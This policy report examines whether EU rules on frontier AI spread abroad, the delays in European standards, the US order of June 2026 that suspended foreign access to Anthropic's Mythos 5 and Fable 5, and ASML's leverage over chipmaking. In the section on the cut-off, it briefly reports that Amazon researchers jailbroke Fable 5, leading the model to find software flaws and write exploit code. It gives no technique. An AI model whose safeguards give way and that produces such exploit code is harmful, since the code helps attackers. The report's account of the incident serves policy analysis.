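Developers have often found it easy to release products later in Europe than elsewhere. Ireland's privacy regulator raised concerns about Google's chatbot Bard, which opened to EU users in July 2023, about four months after its launch in the United States and Britain. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU in February 2025, more than two months after the American launch.

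When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence gave people living in the EU, and companies based mainly there, no right to use the versions that could process images. Meta had earlier complained that European regulation was unpredictable. Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere had built on those models. Because it used the licence to restrict access, Meta did not need to train a different model for Europe or change the one it offered to everyone else.

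These cases count against a strong Brussels Effect, but they are weaker evidence about the AI Act. All four happened before the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, and the companies mostly complained about privacy and competition law. Sora was also late in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply. Companies may also blame regulation for delays that have other causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity. Still, a company that can delay a European release over privacy rules can also do so over safety rules. Such a delay would do little to reduce catastrophic risk, since a model can cause a worldwide disaster without being on sale in Europe.

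### Did American states copy the EU?

Siegmann and Anderljung thought that the EU was unlikely to influence American federal law but that states might follow it. California had already adopted a privacy law similar to the GDPR. Two states now have laws on frontier AI that resemble the EU's rules: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

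| | AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
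| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because lawmakers with the same problem may reach the same answer. Copied wording or an unusual number would be stronger evidence, and here the number suggests a source in Washington. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations, as did SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 also required developers to write safety plans, and its sponsor introduced it nine months before the first draft of the Code. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York said that her state's law built on California's.

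The definitions of harm also differ. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues (2026), who found that California's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the AI Act. California's law also does not require developers to report near misses, and it provides no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report.

The clearest link to Europe is an August 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU's Code, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency, as complying with California's rules. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung had described how a company that already follows EU rules might ask other governments to accept them so that it doesn't have to follow two sets. They knew of only one EU regulation that had spread this way, a scheme for environmental management. California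 did not adopt OpenAI's proposal. SB 53 lets the state accept certain federal rules in place of its own incident reporting, but not foreign ones.

The Code may therefore have made SB 53 easier for companies to accept, since most of them had just agreed to do similar work for the EU, but there is much less reason to think that it supplied the law's content. As American states adopt similar duties, it also becomes harder to attribute changes in developers' behaviour to the EU. For example, Anthropic's publication of a framework is no longer evidence of a Brussels Effect, because California requires it.

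### What have other countries enacted?

Schwab and colleagues examined the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Five are European: the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The other fifteen include Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the original legal texts for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded where they found no provisions, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction.

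Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but few had made them binding. Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 per cent) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, whose binding rules come from the EU.

Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, but only two place binding duties on a model's developer: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. Their abstract contradicts this count by recognising such a duty only in the EU. They consistently find that no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU has a binding duty for developers to report serious incidents.

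South Korea is the best candidate for EU influence. It is the only jurisdiction in the sample besides the EU that combines a compute threshold with a power to designate models. But its threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as the American one, and a model must also meet tests of technical advancement and severity. A model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties but not South Korea's. South Korea's law also does not mention catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control.

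Chile came closer to copying the AI Act, with a government bill that one expert described as closely modelled on it. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed that version at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria would also place duties on developers, but none has passed. Other countries that have borrowed from the AI Act have mostly taken its category of high-risk systems. None has adopted by name its category of general-purpose models, the part of the Act that deals with frontier AI.

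This result is weaker than Siegmann and Anderljung expected. They predicted that EU-style laws would spread most easily to smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies to oppose them. Chile's bill stalled even though the country has no such companies. They also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU, because China had borrowed European rules on chemicals, hazardous substances and privacy. But they noted that China had regulated recommendation algorithms before the EU did, which left less for it to copy.

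Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that the EU could once influence technology companies worldwide because its rules attracted little political attention, but that AI regulation now attracts more. The American government now treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter. That would make it riskier for America's allies to copy EU rules openly, though domestic opposition seems enough to explain what happened in Chile.

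The study probably makes the EU look somewhat more exceptional than it is. The researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act, so a country that controls the same risks in a different way could score poorly. They also recorded what legal texts require, not how people behave. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan take ministry guidance as an order, even when it has no legal force. Laws can also take many years to pass, so a count from July 2026 cannot rule out a later effect.

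### How technical standards work

A law may require an AI system to be "robust" without saying how to measure robustness. Technical standards fill in such details. A recognised European standards organisation writes a harmonised standard at the Commission's request, to turn legal requirements into specifications that engineers can apply. For AI, this is done by JTC 21, a joint committee that the organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its experts come from industry, research and civil society, and join through national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but do not write the text.

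When the committee has finished, the Commission checks the standard against the law. If it approves, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then get a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not provide. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Companies may comply another way, but then they have to prove that they comply. A voluntary standard can therefore shape an industry almost as much as a law.

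The AI standards are late. According to a presentation from the Council of the European Union, the Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

Smith attributes the delay to the task's complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no equivalent in existing international work. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if national members had already approved the draft during consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this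 an exceptional and temporary measure. Skipping the vote saved time, but comments from that consultation had to wait for the next version.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, fifteen months after the original deadline. It describes a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to complying with Article 17 of the Act, which applies to high-risk systems. The Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal in October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. By then the European Union had already postponed the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus, giving the late standards as one reason.

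### European and international standards

Standards can spread further than laws because companies in any country can use them without waiting for a parliament. The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work together on AI. The Vienna Agreement lets the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) adopt an ISO standard in full as a European one. European experts also help write ISO standards, and the EU has often used this route to promote its product safety rules abroad.

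The EU prefers to use international standards, but existing ones do not always fit its law. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The Commission decided that the standard's aims and definitions did not match the Act's, and asked for EN 18286 instead. A company that follows only the international standard therefore gets no presumption of conformity in the EU. The new European standard could influence later ISO work, but the United States and China have become more active in international AI standards and may want different ones.

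None of this yet applies to frontier models. The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems, and Schwab and colleagues found no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Article 55 of the AI Act allows developers to rely on the Code of Practice until such a standard exists. The main advantage of a code is speed. Experts wrote the Code in about ten months, while the first AI standard took more than three years from the Commission's request, even though it covered quality management, an already familiar subject. Testing whether a model would resist human control is less familiar, and researchers still disagree about which tests work. A committee that needs broad agreement would therefore struggle to settle on a method, and its standard could be out of date before the Official Journal listed it.

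California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. If European experts wrote a good standard for testing frontier models and ISO adopted it, American developers would have to address it at home as well as in Europe, though they could explain that they had chosen a different approach.

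## Can Europe secure access to American and Chinese models?

European rules affect only models that developers are willing and allowed to sell in Europe. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two most capable models, and for almost three weeks Europeans could not use the one that was publicly available. The economic damage was small, but the order showed that European access to American models depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

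### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. That skill can help defenders repair their systems or attackers break into them, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Most of the first partners were American, though Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

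EU institutions had to negotiate for access. By May the Commission was also discussing access to a similar OpenAI model (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). After meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to join Glasswing, which would have made ENISA the first EU agency with access to Mythos (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). But the EU first had to set up secure arrangements, and ENISA confirmed that it did not yet have access (Digital Watch, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). The two sides were still negotiating how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model.

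On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

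Anthropic argued that the order was disproportionate. Amazon's technique had led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In tests that Anthropic describes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but The New York Times reported that some of the officials involved also came to think the document that had prompted the alarm was misleading.

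Two days after the order, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The Commission then held talks with the White House. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain had tested Mythos well before the EU could, but its good relationship with Anthropic did not help it with the American government. The Next Web also lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access, but ENISA had said in early June that it had none, so the order more likely interrupted negotiations over access.

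Washington lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, as Lutnick confirmed publicly (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and had promised the American government earlier access to new models. These explanations for the restoration include nothing that Europe offered.

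ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the first partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). It did not yet have access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1 (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026)). OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Competition between American developers therefore gave Europe some protection, though a broader order could have covered OpenAI too.

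### Was it a "kill switch"?

French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left took the order as proof that Washington could switch off technology Europe depends on. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that this misreads what happened. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When they turned to the law, the strongest measure they could use immediately was export controls, which apply to foreigners. No other law let the government stop Americans from using an American model at home as quickly. On this reading, the government was trying to enforce AI safety with a law unsuited to that purpose.

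The legal details support Christakis on the poor fit. The order had two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also points out that the Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that it is a stretch to say Anthropic has "released" the technology to foreigners who use Fable inside the United States, because they receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code.

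However, the weak legal basis did not protect European users, because a company that has to obey an order at once cannot wait for a court to rule on it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The decision also needed few people's agreement. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

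The order in which access returned is the best evidence against Christakis's reading. From 26 June, approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners. By then the restriction did separate Americans from allies, whatever its original purpose. ENISA's longer wait may be partly due to the security arrangements it still had to agree with Anthropic.

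Christakis is probably right that nobody designed the order to hurt Europe, but the motive for a shutdown makes little difference to European hospitals and banks, which need to know whether a model will be available tomorrow. Christakis accepts that Europe's dependence is real. He also criticises the nationality rule, which kept the models from a French engineer defending a power grid but would not have stopped an American criminal.

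AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued a week after the order that the short-term harm was limited, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and could do most of the same work, and few European public bodies had built American models deeply into their services. The article also expected the ban to be short, because it covered foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to develop its next models. That protection against a long ban now looks weaker, because the letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees but still excluded most foreign customers. A future order could do the same from the first day and last much longer.

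### The withdrawn rule on chip exports

The Biden administration had already planned to limit European access to AI by restricting chip exports. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let close allies import advanced chips freely and capped most other countries at around 50,000 chips each from 2025 to 2027 (PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*). Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). The rule also controlled exports of closed models' weights.

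The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the exempt places, including ten EU states: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Norway and the United Kingdom are also on the list, but Switzerland is not. The rule therefore restricted the other 17 EU states. Negele and colleagues give a figure of 18, but they may have confused this with the number of exempt places besides the United States, which was 18.

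The restricted states included Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic countries. Five of the nine supercomputers the EU had commissioned were in these countries, as were three more it planned, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*. The three Baltic governments warned in a statement published by Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that the rule could create "artificial divisions" in the single market. The Commission protested too, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 for its own reasons, saying that it stifled American innovation.

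The chip rule was more predictable than the June order. Governments could read the list and the caps months before the rule was due to apply, while Anthropic had to act within hours on a letter that the public had not seen. But the chip rule was more divisive within Europe, because it treated European countries differently and the June order did not. Germany and France would have kept unlimited access, so they had less reason to risk a trade dispute on behalf of Poland.

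### What could Europe offer or withhold?

The EU's most valuable asset is its market. The EU accounts for about 17 per cent of world GDP, and it traded $976 billion with the United States in 2024, more than any other US trading partner. Negele and colleagues point out that the EU has used market access to win concessions before. Switzerland had to accept free movement of people in return for partial access. The revised agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur lets the EU suspend trade benefits after serious violations of the Paris climate agreement. They suggest that the EU could similarly ask AI developers for assurances about the capabilities of the models they offer in Europe, or for commitments on computing capacity.

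American developers have good commercial reason to listen to Europe. Anthropic says its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year (Birchall, *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, 2026). DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) put the company's total revenue at nearly $47 billion a year. If a fifth of that came from the EU, losing the market would cost Anthropic about $780 million in revenue a month. As training becomes more expensive, companies will need foreign customers more.

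In June, Anthropic wanted to sell to Europe, but the US government would not let it. Closing the European market to Anthropic would only have added a European ban to the American one. Europe can use access to its market to get better terms from a developer, such as early access for ENISA. Market access influences the US government only indirectly, when American companies that would lose European sales lobby against a restriction, and this influence is much less certain when officials believe national security is at stake.

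Public procurement has the same limit. President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". European governments could ask for guaranteed service in their contracts, but an American company cannot promise to disobey American law. Governments have also bought few frontier models so far, so threatening to stop would put little pressure on suppliers. They could use contracts more effectively to reduce the damage from a cut-off, for example by requiring that a hospital's software can run on a second supplier's model. This would cost more, and in a survey cited by Birchall, 43 per cent of British organisations said that cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI.

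Refusing American models altogether would hurt European defenders. A European bank, for example, would still have security weaknesses but would lose the best tool for finding them, and attackers may get similar tools elsewhere. Aura Salla, a Member of the European Parliament, took a different view, arguing that Europe was "better off without these models" because of the security risks.

Europe could also offer sites for data centres. Developers are short of computing capacity, according to AI Frontiers, which cites Anthropic's agreement in May to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for it. A developer that ran many of its models in Europe would have more to lose from a dispute. However, Europe's electricity is expensive and its planning process is slow, and developers can often build elsewhere. OpenAI reportedly paused a large British project partly because of energy costs.

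### Would it work to make access conditional on the Code?

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes a more ambitious proposal in *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*. The EU would make access to European data or manufacturing conditional on signing the Code of Practice. The data would come from factories, farms, hospitals and energy companies, and could help developers build specialised AI products. Manufacturing matters because many benefits of AI depend on making physical things, such as AI-designed drugs.

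The proposal would give Europe leverage only if European data and manufacturing were hard to replace. Detailed records from a German machine-tool maker or a Danish drug company may have no close substitute. But a developer can train a leading general-purpose model without them, and can look for industrial partners in the United States, Japan or South Korea. Europe would therefore have more leverage over a company that wants to sell AI for drug discovery or factory automation than over one that wants to build the best chatbot.

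Withholding the asset would also have to hurt developers more than it hurt Europe. This is doubtful for manufacturing, since a European factory that turns away an American customer loses the order immediately, while the customer may only face a delay. Europe would lose less by withholding data, but most of it belongs to individual companies, and the EU would have to stop them from making deals they consider profitable. Once a developer has copied the data, Europe also cannot easily take it back.

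Europe would struggle most to withstand retaliation. The United States could respond with tariffs or limits on chips and models, which could hurt countries that gained nothing from the original demand. ECFR acknowledges that the strategy would need broad agreement among member states.

Even if the threat worked, the gain would be modest, because the Code sets no common limit on risk and most leading American developers have already signed it. The main targets would be Meta and the Chinese developers, and China has a large manufacturing sector of its own. Europe would probably do better to offer data in exchange for something the Code does not guarantee. For example, a group of hospitals could give a developer controlled access to medical records if the developer gave European safety testers early access to its next model. The hospitals could end the arrangement without starting a trade dispute.

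### American pressure on EU digital law

The United States has used its own market to pressure the EU. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulations that he considered unfair to American companies. That July, under threat of a 30 per cent tariff, the EU accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its goods and did not retaliate. In a joint statement in August it confirmed that it would not charge large websites for using European networks, and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It did not agree to change its main laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

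The United States kept up the pressure after the agreement. Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In November Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that the United States could lower its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. After the Commission fined Elon Musk's X €120 million in December, the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had overseen EU digital law, from entering the United States.

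In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Trump lost his fastest way to impose tariffs, but other trade laws still allow them after an investigation into unfair practices. His administration had already threatened such an investigation over a €2.95 billion fine on Google.

ECFR argues that Trump's threat to restrict chips made the EU weaken its digital regulation. The evidence is mixed. The Digital Omnibus did postpone the rules for high-risk AI, but late standards and complaints from European companies also explain the delay. The EU kept the duties for frontier models and continued to fine American platforms. Its clearest concessions were on tariffs, network charges and purchases. Pressure could still affect how strictly the Commission enforces the AI Act, but this would be harder to detect because the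 Commission does not announce when it decides against opening an investigation.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has a law for this kind of pressure. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets it respond when another government uses trade or investment measures to force a change in policy. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the case for it grew when China blocked imports from Lithuania in a dispute over Taiwan. The procedure has four steps:

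1. The Commission examines whether a foreign measure, or the threat of one, is coercion. This should normally take no more than four months.
2. The Council decides whether to accept that finding. It needs a qualified majority and normally has eight to ten weeks.
3. The Commission negotiates with the other government and may seek mediation.
4. If this fails, the Commission can adopt countermeasures under a procedure in which member states vote in a committee. It can impose tariffs, restrict services and investment, exclude companies from public contracts or limit the protection of intellectual property.

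A single government cannot stop the Council from finding that coercion has occurred, but four or more can if they represent over 35 per cent of the EU's population. Germany and Italy, both large exporters to the United States, together have almost a third of that population and would need only a few other governments to join them.

The EU did not start this procedure during the tariff disputes of 2025, or in January 2026, when Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland and Macron called for the instrument's use. Trump withdrew that threat within days. Negele and colleagues attribute the EU's hesitation to the member states' different economic interests, which weaken the will to use countermeasures. Dependence on American military support, especially during the war in Ukraine, made a trade conflict even riskier. The instrument can deter without being used only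 if the other side believes that enough governments would vote to use it.

The instrument would probably not have applied to the June cut-off. The American order contained no demand on the EU, so it was hard to describe as an attempt to change European policy. A threat to withhold models unless the Commission dropped a case against OpenAI would fit the definition much better. Even then, the first two steps could take about six months, while the June order lasted less than three weeks. Restricting American AI services in response would take away the models that Europe wanted to keep. Countermeasures against other American exports would make more sense, although European buyers would pay part of the cost.

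### Are Chinese models a dependable fallback?

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so European companies can run them on their own computers. AI Frontiers notes that businesses often prefer cheaper Chinese models to frontier American ones because they choose by task and price. It is difficult to measure how far European firms rely on Chinese models, because a company can download a model once, adapt it and sell a product without saying where the model came from.

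European regulators have mostly acted against Chinese apps and online services, which can send personal data to China. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, and in July the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state administration.

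When a French company runs a downloaded model on a server in France, regulators have less reason to object under data protection law, because the data can stay there. But the company still cannot easily check whether the developer trained the model to behave differently in certain situations, and anyone with the weights can remove safeguards against misuse. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the AI Act, but the Commission can do little to enforce the Act against a Chinese developer that has no European office and few paying customers in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a model normally takes on the duties of a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, so most European users of Chinese models do not take on those duties.

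Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off downloaded weights, which gives them a clear advantage over Fable 5 as a fallback. They would also have been good enough for some of the work at issue in June, since Kimi K2.7 could find the software flaws in Amazon's report. But a stored model does not improve. Suppose Europe lost access to all new foreign models and kept a Chinese one that was seven months behind the frontier, the average gap that Epoch AI found. A year later it would be 19 months behind, unless Europeans could improve it themselves. That might not matter for translating documents, but it could matter a great deal for cyber-defence, where attackers may have newer models.

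Europe's access to future Chinese models is less dependable than its access to the ones it already has. A developer can stop publishing weights when it wants to earn more from its best model, and the Chinese government could restrict their release for security reasons, much as the American government restricted Fable. European companies would also need chips to run the models, and American companies design most of the advanced ones. A Chinese model on Nvidia chips in Frankfurt would keep working after another order like the one of 12 June, but a limit on chip exports could prevent the company running it from expanding the service.

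## How much bargaining power does ASML give Europe?

The companies that manufacture the most advanced AI chips all need machines from ASML. This makes the Dutch firm a chokepoint, meaning a supplier that others need and that has few or no substitutes. So far, ASML's position has helped the Dutch government influence the timing of export controls on China, but there is little evidence that it has let the Dutch change American policy.

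### What ASML makes

ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon wafers. Each machine shines light through a patterned mask, or reflects it off one, onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The chipmaker washes away the parts the light has softened, etches the exposed silicon with chemicals, and repeats the process for each layer of the chip.

Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. A standard formula in optics gives the approximate limit:

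smallest detail ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and k covers the rest of the process. A value of 0.28 for k is close to the practical limit. ASML's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, thanks to a film of water between lens and wafer. Its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and most have an aperture of 0.33:

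- DUV immersion: 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres
- EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 11 nanometres

Chipmakers can get finer patterns from a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure adds cost and causes more defects. Dylan writes in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that DUV immersion machines can make chips down to the "7-nanometre" generation, and that the "5-nanometre" generation and beyond need EUV. These names do not give the size of any part of the chip. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used DUV machines to make AI chips for Huawei, which is why the United States wants to restrict both DUV and EUV machines.

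### Why does nobody else make EUV machines?

EUV light is hard to produce. Inside the machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, so they emit the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds it with lasers from another German company, Trumpf.

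ASML's monopoly began partly with American research. In 1996 Congress cut funding for EUV, and Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. Trade tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, ASML's main competitors, but ASML was allowed in and received a licence to build the machines. It then bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence. According to Dylan, this left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

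A new competitor to ASML would need tens of billions of dollars, comparable suppliers and engineers with years of practical experience. Canon has invested in a different method, which stamps circuits onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too quickly for the most advanced chips. In DUV immersion lithography, ASML's only competitor is Nikon, which has a much smaller share of the market.

China is trying to build its own DUV and EUV machines. In September 2025 the press reported that SMIC was testing a DUV immersion machine from a Shanghai start-up. In December 2025 reports described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, built with the help of former ASML engineers. It could generate EUV light but had not made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. Even a prototype that made working chips would be far from a machine that a factory can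 run day and night, so China will probably depend on ASML for some years, though for less time in DUV than in EUV.

### The case for indispensability

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argue that Europe can gain sovereignty by being indispensable. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) summarises their reasoning. The United States wants to keep China from making advanced chips, but restricting American equipment is not enough, because China could still buy lithography machines from the Netherlands. The United States therefore needs Dutch cooperation, and Europe can ask for something in return. The Europe 2031 scenario also treats ASML as one of Europe's few remaining sources of leverage.

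This argument only requires the Netherlands to withhold its help with a policy that the United States cares about, not to threaten to cut off Intel or TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Casteels considers the reasoning sound but thinks it treats Europe and the Netherlands as the same thing. France or Poland might want to use ASML to secure access to American AI models, but the Dutch government controls the export licences, so Washington only has to negotiate with the Dutch.

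Europe also matters little to ASML as a customer. ASML's revenue in 2025 was more than €32 billion, of which less than 1 per cent came from Europe and almost all the rest from Asia and the United States. The EU therefore cannot put much pressure on ASML by threatening its European sales. The EU does benefit from the company's spending, since ASML paid its suppliers €16 billion in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

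### How the United States can control Dutch machines

The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software. If the US Commerce Department applies the rule to a type of machine, ASML needs an American licence to ship it to China, even from the Netherlands. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that if a company ignored the rule, the United States could cut it off from American technology, fine it or seize its assets.

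Under a related rule, a foreign product going to China is normally subject to American controls only if controlled American content makes up more than a quarter of its value. The United States can lower this threshold to zero for particular products, so that a single controlled American component is enough.

ASML cannot easily avoid either rule. Its EUV light source comes from San Diego, it has a large research site in Connecticut, and it develops defect-inspection equipment in San Jose. Its machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software. In theory ASML could replace these parts over time, and some American officials worried that heavy use of the rule would encourage it to. But the EUV light source is one of the hardest parts of the machine to rebuild.

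### The US-Dutch negotiations of 2022 to 2024

The best evidence on Dutch leverage comes from negotiations over DUV immersion machines. Dylan, a Harvard researcher who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials who had taken part. The governments acted in this order:

| Date | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
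| January 2023 | Both | Reach an unpublished deal to limit DUV immersion exports to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Announces a licence requirement for the most precise DUV immersion machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Claims control over less precise models if they are for advanced chips |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revokes licences for two of the most precise models |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for the less precise models |
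| December 2024 | United States | Uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule on ASML machines shipped from third countries |

"Precise" here refers to overlay, which is how closely the machine lines up one layer of a circuit with the layer below. The Dutch rule of June 2023 covered machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, and the American rule that October extended this to 2.4 nanometres. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, also after American pressure, so they were not part of the dispute.

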